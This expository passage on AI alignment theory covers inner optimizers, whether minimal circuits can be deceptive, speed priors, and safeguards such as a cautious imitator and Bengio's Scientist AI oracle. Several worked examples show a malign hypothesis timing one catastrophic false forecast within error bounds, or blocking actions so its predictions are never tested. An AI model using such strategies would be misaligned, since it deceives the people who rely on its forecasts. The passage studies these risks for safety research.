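If wasted computation favors inner optimizers, a search that permits no waste might exclude them. In 2018, Christiano made this idea precise by asking whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a fixed network of gates, each of which combines a few bits into one. It has no loops, so a calculation that a short program repeats 1,000 times needs 1,000 copies of the gates. A circuit's size therefore measures how much computation it does, not how short its description could be.

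One intuition is that the smallest circuit that predicts well can't contain a planner. Suppose that a planner's circuit uses 1,000 gates to decide whether to predict well and a million gates to make the prediction. During testing, it always decides to predict well. Replacing the 1,000 gates with a fixed "yes" gives a circuit that scores just as well and can never decide to stop predicting. This circuit is smaller, so the planner's circuit was not the smallest.

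Xu replies to the similar argument about program length by saying that a simulated civilization's program has no instruction to delete. This reply doesn't apply to circuits, because every thought the civilization's members have takes gates, even though their motives may not make the program any longer.

The argument is incomplete, as Christiano said. It relies on words such as "daemon" and "optimization" that have no exact definition. It also assumes that the planner's reasoning about whether to cooperate is separate from its reasoning about the street. A circuit could mix the two, and in an extreme case it could be encrypted so that no efficient method could separate them. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof could not rely on an efficient method for converting any planner into one.

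A commenter proposed a counterexample in which a circuit must predict what Christiano would say after thinking for n steps, for any n up to some limit. The natural circuit simulates every step and then selects his answer after step n. A smaller circuit skips the selection and always outputs his answer after the last step. If Christiano resolves not to change his mind after step n on any question that could appear in a test, both circuits pass every test. On other questions, he can use the extra steps to decide what the smaller circuit outputs.

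That example shows that making a circuit smaller can remove a part that limited an agent's control, which the original intuition didn't account for. But the circuit contains an agent because its task is to predict a person, so the example doesn't show that a minimal circuit for an ordinary problem would contain one.

### A task whose fastest solution runs a search

Evan Hubinger, who had worked on the question at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, gave a different counterexample in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He agreed that deception takes time, since a deceptive program has to keep checking whether its test is over. But he argued that a minimal circuit could run a search, and that the search could find a program which is not minimal:

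1. Take a large set of tasks such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples". Assume that the smallest circuit with a good enough average score is one that trains a model on the examples and then runs it.
2. Assume that on one of these tasks, the model it finds is deceptive.
3. Combine all the tasks into a single large task, which begins by choosing one of them at random and then stays with it.
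4. A circuit's expected score on the large task equals its average score on the original ones. The smallest circuit that scores well enough is therefore the same circuit as before.
5. Whenever the large task begins with the bad case, this circuit finds the deceptive model and runs it.

The pressure for efficiency applies to the whole circuit, so it favours a fast way of finding a model, which may not find the fastest model. If the quickest method is to look for simple models that fit the examples, the circuit will have all the problems of a preference for simplicity. Hubinger called the difficulty of applying the efficiency constraint to the inner search "forwarding the guarantee", and had no solution to it.

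The first assumption needs an explanation of why the circuit wouldn't just store the answers. Hubinger replied that a stored table grows with every problem, while a learning algorithm doesn't have to. If each table entry took 100 gates and a learning algorithm took a million, the algorithm would be smaller than the table once there were more than 10,000 problems.

A critic objected that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write the direct program, not because it is the fastest way to classify images. The critic argued that the pressure that removes deception should also remove any search whose result could be built into the circuit. Hubinger gave the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. There are far too many such functions to store, and he would be surprised if anything were much faster than going downhill step by step. The critic still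 expected the fastest circuit to use good shortcuts for the particular problem instead of a general search.

Another commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any property a circuit might have. The proof establishes that the question is the same for a set of tasks as for a single task, and the rest of the argument depends on the two assumptions. The first is plausible for a predictor that has to deal with many unfamiliar sources of data, because it can't store a model of each one in advance. The second is that a fast search sometimes produces a deceptive model, which is most of what was in dispute.

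Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on time to make inner optimizers less likely, because the outer search will do more of the optimization in advance. But if an inner optimizer does appear, these limits may give it the wrong goal. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe might slightly reduce its chances of having children 20 years later, which takes much longer than disliking pain. Time limits could similarly favour quick substitutes for the intended goal, even when they are less accurate.

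### Speed priors and cut-off induction

A predictor that weighs many programs can penalize slow ones without insisting on the smallest circuit. A common form of speed prior gives a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps the weight

2^(−ℓ) / t

so that doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit of length. This is a mild penalty. If modelling our universe up to the present took 10^120 steps, an invented figure, the speed prior would add about 399 bits to the 600 bits of the intended generator. The rival would have to pay for its own universe and for everything its civilization calculates.

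Even a 399-bit penalty may not exclude a slow program that predicts well. If the program lost a thousandth of a bit less than its faster competitors on each bit of data, it would make up the penalty after 399,000 bits, or about 50 kilobytes, which a street camera can produce in a second.

Cut-off induction uses only programs of at most L bits, stops any program that takes more than T steps to produce a bit, and weights the rest by length, as the universal prior does. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) such programs, so a large enough computer could run them all. With a realistic T, none of them can simulate a universe from its beginning, so the civilizations in Christiano's argument do not arise.

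The intended generator disappears with them, as it does under any tight limit on running time. Realizability then fails, and the search has to select some other program. Suppose L is 10,000 bits and a good description of the street, with its buildings, bus times and habits, takes a million bits. No program on the list can contain that description. To predict the street well, a program has to learn the missing 990,000 bits from the pictures.

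The winner may therefore be another induction algorithm. Its way of deciding which patterns to expect amounts to a prior that nobody chose or inspected. The outer predictor will still follow the winner's predictions closely. The outer predictor's total loss can exceed the winner's by at most 10,000 bits, by the same argument that gave the universal prior its guarantee.

The inner algorithm also has to run within T steps per bit, so it can't simulate universes either. But it could reason about them as Kosoy's summoned being does, which takes far less computation, and conclude that it is probably in a simulation. Or it could be a planner with its own goal that learns more in T steps than its competitors because it chooses its calculations carefully.

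The efficiency gap leaves plenty of room for such a planner. The outer predictor runs up to 2^10,001 programs and cannot identify the useful ones in advance, while the winning program uses only its own T steps. The owners could lower L and T until no general learning algorithm fits, but then none of the predictor's programs could learn the street.

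## What error bounds guarantee, and predictors that decline to answer

If the owners of a predictor could limit the harm that any of its hypotheses does, they might not need to know what the hypotheses contain. The guarantee on total loss caps the predictor's extra loss at K(μ) bits when the true source μ is on its list, so a planner inside one of the hypotheses can't keep giving false forecasts without exceeding the cap. But the planner can give accurate forecasts for years and save the false ones for the steps that matter most to it.

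### A late error that stays within the bound

Suppose the intended generator takes 600 bits to describe and a malign rival takes 580. The rival starts with 2^20, or about a million, times the generator's weight. For the first million steps, the two make identical forecasts. One hypothesis gains on another only when their forecasts differ, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. By then all the other hypotheses have failed, so the generator holds about a millionth of the total weight.

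At the following step, the generator is certain that a bus will enter the junction. The rival gives this a probability of zero, and the bus arrives. The mixture had given it a probability of

(1 · 1 + 2^20 · 0) / (1 + 2^20) = 1/1,048,577

The predictor loses log₂(1,048,577) bits, or about 20, on this step. The rival's weight then falls to zero, and all later forecasts are accurate. Even if the predictor had already lost 580 bits while shifting its weight onto these two hypotheses, its total loss would be 600 bits, which is within the bound.

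A loss of 20 bits over a million steps averages 0.00002 bits per step, too little to notice in a record of average accuracy. But anyone who used that one forecast to set the traffic lights was relying on a prediction that the junction would almost certainly be empty.

The bound limits how often this can happen, since 30 errors of 20 bits each would use up all 600 bits. That limit is reassuring if each error costs a little money, but much less so if the first one is irreversible.

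The rival could also use up its lead gradually. If it gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an event to which the generator gives probability 1, it loses about 10 bits of its lead and keeps the other 10. The mixture still gives that event a probability of only about 1 in 1,000, and the rival has enough weight left to mislead the owners again.

A late error can occur without an agent. The 580-bit program might be a good model of the street in dry weather, and the 600-bit program might be the same model with snow included. After a million dry steps, the predictor would rely almost entirely on the shorter program, and it would lose up to 20 more bits when snow first fell. Unlike the weather, a planner can time an error for a day when it would be useful.

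The planner can make some false forecasts without losing any weight. If the owners ask what closing the road would do, the planner can falsely predict a disaster. The owners then leave the road open, so no picture ever contradicts the forecast.

### The 2025 exchange about error bounds

Two commenters argued about this in 2025 under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. One defended cut-off induction as a computable predictor that works well. The other asked how anyone could know that the programs it favours have no goals of their own, or that they will keep working on new data.

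The defender answered by pointing to the bound on prediction error. The sceptic understood such bounds to hold only asymptotically or on average, so an inner optimizer could wait arbitrarily long before making a false prediction, or lie only about options that nobody was likely to choose. The sceptic offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the bounds rule such optimizers out.

The defender pointed out that the bound covers total expected error over all the data, so it applies from the first data point, not just eventually. The sceptic already knew this and replied that an inner optimizer also predicts very well on average, so it can stay far below the bound while choosing when to make its errors.

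The sceptic was right about this. The rival in the 20-bit example behaves this way, and nothing in the defender's replies rules it out. The bound does rule out a hypothesis that constantly misleads the predictor, but the defender needed a stronger result.

The defender also doubted, for a separate reason, that an inner predictor would come to dominate. A general predictor that works out the right program and runs it is almost never the shortest way to write that program, so the program itself should have more weight. The sceptic replied that in a moderately complex world, many general predictors have shorter descriptions than the world does. This matters most when a length limit excludes the right program, because that program then can't outweigh the inner predictor.

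The defender also noted that the theorem assumes that programs can only output predictions. A program on a real computer might try to interfere with the hardware that runs it, and no bound on log loss covers that.

### Acting only when the plausible hypotheses agree

In the 20-bit example, the predictor's hypotheses included the right one, but it got only a millionth of the weight. One remedy is to stop averaging and let any plausible hypothesis block an action. Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda developed this idea in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which they introduced in the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*.

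Their system is an imitator. It learns to act as a human demonstrator would, in a world that never restarts. Earlier theoretical work mostly assumed restarts, which make learning easier and limit the damage from any one mistake. The imitator proceeds as follows:

1. It updates the weight of every hypothesis about the demonstrator, as a Bayesian mixture does.
2. It keeps the hypotheses whose weight is above a threshold.
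3. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives.
4. It acts with those probabilities, which usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the demonstrator operates the traffic lights and two hypotheses about her remain above the threshold. The true hypothesis is in the first column.

| | True hypothesis | Other hypothesis | Imitator |
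|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to red | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Leave on green | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Ask the demonstrator | | | 20% |

If the true hypothesis assigns zero probability to a disastrous action, the imitator never takes that action, however much weight the other hypotheses have.

If an event would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted the whole time, the main theorem puts an upper limit on its probability when the imitator acts instead. This holds even though the imitator starts in total ignorance and its questions to the demonstrator rapidly become less frequent. Because the theorem covers any such event, it also limits what an inner optimizer could achieve.

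A simplified calculation shows why the two results belong together. Let d be the probability that the demonstrator would take some action, and let q be the probability that the imitator asks her. The imitator takes the action by itself with a probability of at most d. It can also ask her and have her choose that action, which has a probability of q · d. In total, the action's probability is at most

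d + q · d = (1 + q) · d

In the table, for instance, red has a total probability of 70 + 0.2 × 70 = 84 per cent, which is 1.2 times the demonstrator's. Over many steps these factors multiply. If the values of q never add up to more than Q, no event can become more than e^Q times as likely as it would have been under the demonstrator. With Q = 2, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator would have a chance below eight in a billion. This calculation gives no such limit for an imitator that never stopped asking.

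The theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the true model of the demonstrator has some prior weight. Cohen and his co-authors consider this less of a problem for an imitator than for a predictor of the whole world, because the imitator's computer can be bigger than the demonstrator it models. The threshold also has to be low enough to keep the true hypothesis. The demonstrator has to be available whenever the imitator queries it, and no disaster can happen while the imitator waits.

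A forecaster also has no one to ask when its plausible hypotheses disagree. The person at the traffic lights can say what she would do, but no one can tell the camera's predictor what the next picture will show. It can only decline to answer, which leaves its owners without a forecast. The method is therefore better suited to predicting people who can answer questions than to predicting what happens on a street.

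### How low the threshold has to be

After the million steps in the 20-bit example, the generator has about a millionth of the weight. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the system would discard the generator and keep only the rival. There would then be no disagreement between hypotheses to make the system decline to answer, so it would make the disastrous forecast. The system needs a threshold below 2^(−20) to keep the generator.

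The threshold also needs a margin, because the true hypothesis can lose weight through bad luck when the data are partly random. By a standard result about Bayesian mixtures, a true hypothesis with weight w now has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever falling below w/1,000. A threshold of about 2^(−30) would therefore keep the generator for ever with at least 99.9 per cent probability.

That threshold would not have worked at the beginning, when the generator had a weight of only 2^(−600). The system would first have to watch for a long time without acting, or learn a great deal from other data, until the generator had enough weight for the threshold to work. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* suggested the same thing, but doubted that even this would make the truth probable enough.

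Lowering the threshold includes more hypotheses. The weights add up to at most 1, so no more than 100 hypotheses can each have a weight over 1 per cent, but about a million can each have a weight over 2^(−20). If any of them disagrees with the others, the predictor has to ask a question.

The commenter described a case in which nearly all of them do. There are N equally weighted hypotheses about a person, only one of which is right, and the system has to make N decisions. On one decision, which it can't identify in advance, all the wrong hypotheses favor the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis implies that the right action would be a catastrophe. One hypothesis therefore disagrees with the rest on every decision, and the system can't tell whether it is the right one, so it has to ask the person every time. The number of questions grows in proportion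 to N, which is 1 divided by the prior probability of the truth. The usual bounds for Bayesian prediction grow only with the logarithm of N. If the true hypothesis has a prior probability of 2^(−600), N is 2^600 and its base-2 logarithm is 600.

One of the authors accepted this and said the paper's bound was even worse, but thought the case was far from anything that would happen in practice. If the first observation is a paragraph of ordinary text, at least half the models with more prior weight than the truth would have predicted something else. As long as each observation removes half of the models still ahead of the truth, the number of observations needed grows only logarithmically with how many there were at the start.

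This may stop once all the models still ahead can predict correctly and err only on purpose. By then, the author argued, the size of the problem depends on the ratio of the treacherous models' weight to the truth's weight, and no longer on the truth's tiny prior. Some moments are also particularly good for treachery, and if many treacherous models choose the same one, a single question can remove them all.

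### Counting the questions

Another commenter turned this into an algorithm. The commenter assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, so the algorithm starts by discarding every hypothesis with a lower weight. The commenter also assumes that the malign hypotheses have a combined weight of at most ε and, to keep the analysis short, that every hypothesis makes definite predictions and each answer is 0 or 1.

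At each step, let p₀ be the total weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict a 0, and p₁ the total weight of those that predict a 1. The system outputs 0 if p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts a 1. It outputs 1 under the same conditions with 0 and 1 swapped, and otherwise it asks.

A majority larger than ε would still be a majority if every malign hypothesis were removed, so the system gives only answers it would also have given without them. The commenter assumed that a predictor with no malign hypotheses is safe.

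The number of questions has two parts. While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the system asks only if the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of the weight. This can happen about log₂(1/ε) times. Once the surviving weight is down to about ε, each answer removes at least one hypothesis, which has a weight of at least δ. This can happen about ε/δ times. The total is roughly

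log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

In the 20-bit example, ε is 2^(−580) and δ is 2^(−600). The first part comes to 580 questions, and the second to about a million. The length of the descriptions hardly affects the total, because nearly all the questions come from the lead that malign hypotheses have over the truth. The table gives the worst case for three leads, assuming a person answers one question every second.

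| Lead of the malign hypotheses | Questions (ε/δ) | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 12 days |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^22 years |

The second row is the lead in the invented ledger. A commenter who accepted the analysis assigned significant probability to the third row or worse.

People are also not deterministic. A malign hypothesis could shift the probabilities slightly at many steps, and it would take a lot of data to tell it apart from the truth. The same commenter expected the number of questions to rise to about the square of ε/δ, which would turn the million questions in the first row into a trillion. One of the original paper's authors was less sure that the method would work here at all. A series of probabilities can shrink towards zero while its sum grows without limit, so a system might ask less and less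 often but never stop.

### Whether the lead can be kept small

The commenter who proposed the algorithm first thought that a large lead for malign hypotheses would not matter. They reasoned that malign hypotheses could have one only if the laws of our universe had a much shorter description as part of a simulation. That would be strong evidence that we are in a simulation, and we would then have more serious problems than AI. The commenter later withdrew this argument because a malign hypothesis can gain its lead from a shorter bridge rule, as in Kosoy's story of the summoned being.

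The commenter then proposed a prior that would remove this advantage. It draws a program from the universal prior to serve as the physics, then draws a large number n and a random machine with n internal states, which turns the program's output into observations. Every hypothesis then gets a long bridge rule, so a malign hypothesis gains little from needing only a short one.

A critic had once considered something similar and found a problem with giant universes that carry out every possible computation. A hypothesis could use such a universe as its physics and leave the long bridge rule to select one particular computation, apparently without losing any prior weight. The reply was that the rule does reduce the hypothesis's weight, because the prior draws its machine at random. The chance that a random machine contains the particular instructions for selecting an n-bit program is far smaller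 than 2^(−n), so specifying the program in the ordinary way gives it much more weight.

The critic was still wary of trying to write down the right prior, because the anthropic update and the choice of programming language would leave other gaps, and simulated agents need only one large enough gap. The reply was that most gaps don't help the agents. If a prior wrongly favours one type of universe, the agents it favours will have evolved in universes of that type and will tend to share the error. They will then aim at other universes of the same type, which makes them worse at predicting ours.

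This seems plausible for errors that the agents share, but the agents could notice some of the gaps on the critic's list. The critic preferred a predictor that keeps up with the agents inside it, so that if they make the anthropic update, the predictor makes it too. Such a predictor wouldn't need a perfect prior, but nobody in the discussion knew how to build one.

### The price of keeping every hypothesis

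Even with a small lead, a system that acts only when its hypotheses agree has to run every plausible one first. A commenter compared training a neural network to searching for the single most probable hypothesis, and thought that efficient learning algorithms would run one hypothesis most of the time. Running all the others too would multiply the compute needed for each forecast by about ε/δ. With a lead of 20 bits, each forecast would take about a million times as much compute.

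The commenter who proposed the algorithm answered that an efficient learner can probably consider several hypotheses without running them all in full. The malign hypothesis is an example, since it has to model both its own world and the one it is trying to influence. The objection was that the malign hypothesis needs to consider only a few hypotheses, while the predictor must consider enough to be sure of including the true one.

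Suggestions for producing such a list with neural networks included training a population of them from different random starting points, with added noise. Another was to train a second network to make the opposite of each forecast and see whether it learned about as easily as the first. If it did, the system would treat the question as open. Neither of these suggestions came with a proof that the truth would be on the list. A search that improves one network by small steps tends to find whichever good solution is easiest to reach, so repeating it may find the same kind of solution each time.

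Asking for help could also fail in many places at once. Systems with similar hypotheses would tend to be uncertain about the same things at the same time, so the cautious ones might all stop together while the less cautious ones carried on.

### A cautious oracle and Scientist AI

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and several co-authors use a similar rule to judge whether an action is safe. Another system proposes the action. The oracle looks for hypotheses that are plausible given the data but pessimistic about the result, and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the true probability of harm. If the bound is too high, the action doesn't go ahead.

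In the 20-bit example, suppose the generator assigns a 30 per cent probability to turning the lights green causing a crash, and the rival assigns zero. The average forecast would be about 3 in 10 million, and the lights would change. An oracle that uses the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis would report 30 per cent. As long as the truth is among the plausible hypotheses, the real probability of a crash can't be higher than the one reported.

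This protects against a planner that wants an action to go ahead, but not against one that wants to prevent it. Any plausible hypothesis can block an action by predicting harm. Once the oracle blocks the action, the prediction is never tested, so the hypothesis keeps its weight and can block the same action again. The imitator avoids this by asking a person, whose answer reduces the weight of the hypotheses that were wrong.

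In 2025, Bengio and his co-authors made a broader proposal called "Scientist AI", a system without goals that would develop theories to explain data and use them to answer questions, with explicit uncertainty about both the theories and the answers. One of its uses would be to check the actions of AI agents.

One argument for such designs is that exact Bayesian inference allows only one correct probability once the prior, the data and the question are fixed, so a process that wanted a different result could get it only by making an error. This would rule out an inner optimizer that did the calculation and then altered the answer, but not simulated agents with enough weight in the prior, because the correct answer would already reflect what those agents wanted.

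No computer can do the exact calculation over a rich set of hypotheses, so the proposal relies on neural networks to approximate it. The bounds on harm apply to the exact weights, but a network that estimates them with a small average error could still be badly wrong about one hypothesis in one situation. A planner inside the network would then have the same opportunity as the rival in the 20-bit example.

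## How a trained network's prior differs from the universal prior

In practice, the camera's owners would probably train a neural network, which is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. The network's architecture is how the formula combines these parameters with an input to produce an output. Training starts from random parameters. Gradient descent then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on some of the data, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many steps, the network predicts the recorded pictures well.

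Many functions, meaning rules that give an output for every possible input, fit the same recorded pictures but disagree about tomorrow's. Training is far more likely to produce some of these functions than others, even though nobody lists hypotheses or gives them weights. This tendency is the network's inductive bias. The architecture contributes to it because far more parameter settings may compute one function than another. The random starting values and gradient descent contribute by making some settings easier to reach. These sources of bias are all in place before any data arrive, so researchers often describe the bias as a prior over functions.

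### A bias towards simple functions

One way to measure this prior is to choose parameters at random and record which function the untrained network computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this with a small network that takes seven bits as input and outputs one. A function assigns one output bit to each of the 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. If they were all equally likely, a sample of 10 billion random networks would almost certainly not contain the same function twice.

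Some functions appeared many times. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89 · r), so the most common one made up about 1 per cent of the sample. If this rule holds for all the functions, which are far too many for any sample to check, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

The common functions were all simple. The researchers wrote each function as a string of 128 bits and estimated its description length with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated pieces. If K̃(f) is this estimate for a function f, theory predicts a bound of the form

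P(f) ≤ 2^(−a · K̃(f) + b)

where a and b are constants that depend on the network. When a is 1, each extra bit of length halves the bound, just as it halves a program's weight in the universal prior.

This bias would matter little if gradient descent chose among the functions that fit the training data in some other way. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), which Valle Pérez and Louis co-wrote, compared how often training produced each function with how often random parameters did, counting only random parameters that fit the training data. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form, which uses a random part of the data at each step.) The two frequencies correlated closely for several standard networks and datasets, so gradient descent did not seem to be the main source of the bias.

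*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees et al., 2025) tested whether the bias toward simple functions explains why networks predict well. The researchers used a type of neuron for which larger random starting weights weaken the bias. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the other 64. A learner with no bias, which picked at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance. When the true function was simple, networks with the strong bias did well and those with the weaker bias made many more errors. When it was very complex, they all did badly. The researchers found a similar pattern in larger networks that classified images.

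Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average one, but it failed because complex functions are so numerous. About 2^K functions have a description length of K bits, so a prior that gives each of them a weight of 2^(−K) gives every level of complexity about the same total weight. If the weight fell only as 2^(−0.9K), the 120-bit functions would together outweigh the 20-bit functions by 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1.

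Other recent work suggests that the simplicity bias depends on the network's design and doesn't always help. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney and Jiang, 2025) builds on evidence that the bias comes from a common type of neuron called a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Teney and Jiang used training to design replacements for particular tasks. For tables of data, regression and some algorithmic problems, the replacements favoured more complex functions and performed better. For images, the best replacements were nearly identical to the ReLU.

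*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) makes the stronger claim that keeping a network's weights as small as possible, a standard aim in training, already acts as a very strong prior for short programs. But training may not reach the solution with the smallest weights. Mingard and colleagues also think much of the recent progress of large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds.

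### Simple for a compressor, simple for a universal machine

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length and so has a simplicity bias of some kind. The argument about civilizations depends on whether networks favour short programs that take a very long time to run.

Experiments that measure simplicity with Lempel–Ziv compression can't show that a trained network's prior favors short programs as the universal prior does. A short program can print the binary digits of π forever, but a compressor that looks for repeated pieces can barely shorten them, so they count as complex by this measure. The data that a simulated civilization writes out would also count as complex, because a short program would produce them only after an extremely long calculation. A bias towards strings that compress easily therefore gives that program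 no advantage.

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes the bolder claim that training a language model is mathematically equivalent to a computable approximation of the universal prior. It proves that the approximation never exceeds the universal prior, because it adds up the weights of only some of the programs. That would be true of any subset of programs, however small, so it doesn't show that the approximation is close.

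### Description length as a share of parameter space

Singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning in neural networks, offers a more exact link. It studies how large a region of parameter space gives about equally good predictions of the data.

The universal prior can be built in a similar way, without an explicit penalty for length. Suppose a machine runs every 1,000-bit program and gives them all equal weight. If a calculation needs only 600 bits, the other 400 can take any value without affecting it, so at least 2^400 of the 2^1,000 programs carry it out. Those 2^400 programs have a combined weight of 2^(−600), which is the weight the universal prior gives a 600-bit program.

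Lucius Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, applies this reasoning to networks. Suppose that all parameter settings in some large region are equally likely at first. Choose one setting, w*, and a tolerance ε, in bits. The description length of w* is then

C(w*, ε) = −log₂(share of the region that matches w* to within ε)

where a setting matches if its log-probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε on every possible input. If one setting in 1,024 matches, the description length is 10 bits. Bushnaq proves that a Bayesian learner's total expected loss over N predictions is at most

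(loss of w*) + C(w*, ε) + N · ε

The proof is like the one for the universal prior. It discards every setting that doesn't match w*, and what remains is large enough to give the bound. A smaller ε reduces the last term but increases the description length, because fewer settings match.

Singular learning theory uses a similar quantity, but it averages the error over the training distribution instead of requiring a match on every input. Each time the tolerance halves, this quantity grows by about λ bits, where λ is called the learning coefficient. Suppose a network has a single parameter w between −1 and 1. If its error is w², the settings with an error below 1/10,000 lie within 1/100 of zero. They make up 1/100 of the range, so the quantity is log₂(100), or 6.6 bits. If its error is w⁴, they lie within 1/10 of zero and make up 1/10 of the range, so the quantity is 3.3 bits. The learning coefficient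 is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. The second solution counts as simpler because it is flatter and so fills more of the range.

Unlike the older theory, Bushnaq's bound does not assume that future data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it would still hold if the owners trained on summer pictures and then had to predict snowy ones. But it limits only the total loss, as the universal prior's guarantee does. It also applies to a learner that averages over all parameter settings, whereas gradient descent ends up with a single setting.

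Bushnaq then asks whether switching from programs to networks changes the prior any more than switching programming languages does. He expects that a universal machine with enough time and memory would predict about as well as a network, apart from a penalty for the bits needed to describe the architecture, because it can simulate the network. For networks to predict about as well as the universal machine, they would have to represent every short, fast program in about as many bits as the machine needs. He thinks this is false for networks in general and unproven for transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

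In the comments on *From SLT to AIT*, he explained that when a short program leaves part of the network unused, the spare parameters would have to be free to take any value, like the 400 spare bits. But in the constructions he tried, some values would disturb the calculation, so each bit of the program added more than one bit of description length. If each one added two, an extra bit of program would divide the weight by four instead of two.

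### Networks trained on random programs

A network might come closer to the universal prior if its training data came from random programs. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this at Google DeepMind, with Hutter among the co-authors:

1. They generated random programs in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions.
2. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and recorded up to 256 symbols of output.
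3. They trained networks to predict each symbol from the ones before it. There were five architectures, each in three sizes.
4. They tested the networks on 6,000 sequences.

Running random programs produces samples from a computable version of the universal prior. To predict these samples as well as possible, a network has to weigh the programs that could have produced the symbols so far. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the network's predictions would converge to that version of the prior if it had unlimited data and were able to learn the best possible predictions.

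Larger networks generally did better, and all the networks beat a reference score calculated from shortened versions of the programs that generated the data. The researchers call this reference rather loose. Sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. Transformers trained on the random programs also became slightly more accurate at tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

In a separate test on a simpler kind of data, for which the best possible predictor is known, the largest transformers matched it, but they did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that any of their networks has the universal prior's generality.

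The experiment shows that a network can learn to do induction. Its parameters stay fixed during a test, so it has to infer the pattern in each sequence from the sequence itself. It is therefore a real example of the inner induction algorithm that cut-off induction might select. The network's prior comes largely from its training data. In this experiment, the data excluded anything that takes more than 1,000 steps to compute, so it included no examples of slow programs that simulate universes. A language model's prior comes mostly from text that people wrote.

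### How much a network can compute

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It predicts each token with a forward pass, in which the input goes through all the model's layers once. Unlike a program in the universal prior, the model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token.

A model with 49 billion active parameters (those it uses for any one token) needs about 10^11 operations for a forward pass, because each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A commonly cited figure for the human brain is 10^15 operations per second. On these figures, a forward pass uses about as many operations as one person's brain performs in a ten-thousandth of a second.

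| Calculation | Operations | Equivalent in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | 10^11 | 1 |
| One brain for a second | 10^15 | 10,000 |
| One brain for a year | 3 × 10^22 | 300 billion |
| A million brains for 1,000 years | 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^20 |

At 100 tokens per second, the computation in the last row would take about 100 billion years. The figure for the brain is very uncertain, but even if it were 1,000 times too high, the computation would still take 100 million years. This estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the universe around the people. A network therefore can't run a civilization inside a forward pass, or even over the longest text anyone would have it write.

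The limit on parameters is much less restrictive. At 16 bits each, 49 billion parameters take up about 98 gigabytes, while the rival in the invented ledger takes only 560 bits to describe. The network could store the rival's program, though it wouldn't have time to run it. It also has room for the million bits that describe the street, which the short programs in cut-off induction had to learn from the pictures. This removes one reason for training to select a general learner, although a model still has to learn from unfamiliar text in order to continue it.

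A forward pass also allows few steps in sequence. Each layer needs the output of the one before it, so a network with 100 layers has only about 100 rounds of calculation, however much it does in each. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that naively imitating a program with s steps would take s layers. Transformers can use shortcuts for some very simple machines, fitting T steps into a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of T. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows how transformer weights can represent computable distributions in general, but only in the limit as the number of layers and the length of the input increase.

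None of these limits rules out a compact optimizer. A search that compared 1,000 plans, at a million operations each, would use 1 per cent of the forward pass and could examine the plans in parallel. A model can also spread a longer calculation over the text it generates, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes 10^15 operations and allows 10,000 times as many sequential steps as a single pass. On the figures above, the brain performs that many operations in a second, but this comparison probably understates what a model can do with them, because a model can write a sensible paragraph with far fewer operations than the brain figure implies a person needs.

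### Search from a single starting point

The universal prior includes every program, so inference from it will find a good one even if that program is unlike the others. Gradient descent starts from one random setting of the network's parameters and moves through nearby settings that lower the loss, so some simple rules are almost impossible to reach.

Suppose each input has 50 bits, and the answer is whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Fifty bits are enough to specify which positions count, so the rule has a short description. Someone who knew the rule had this form could find the positions from a little over 50 random examples by solving a set of linear equations. But a guess with one wrong position gives the right answer on exactly half of all inputs. A network that has nearly found the rule therefore scores no better than one that ignores its input, so gradient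 descent has no signal to follow toward the rule.

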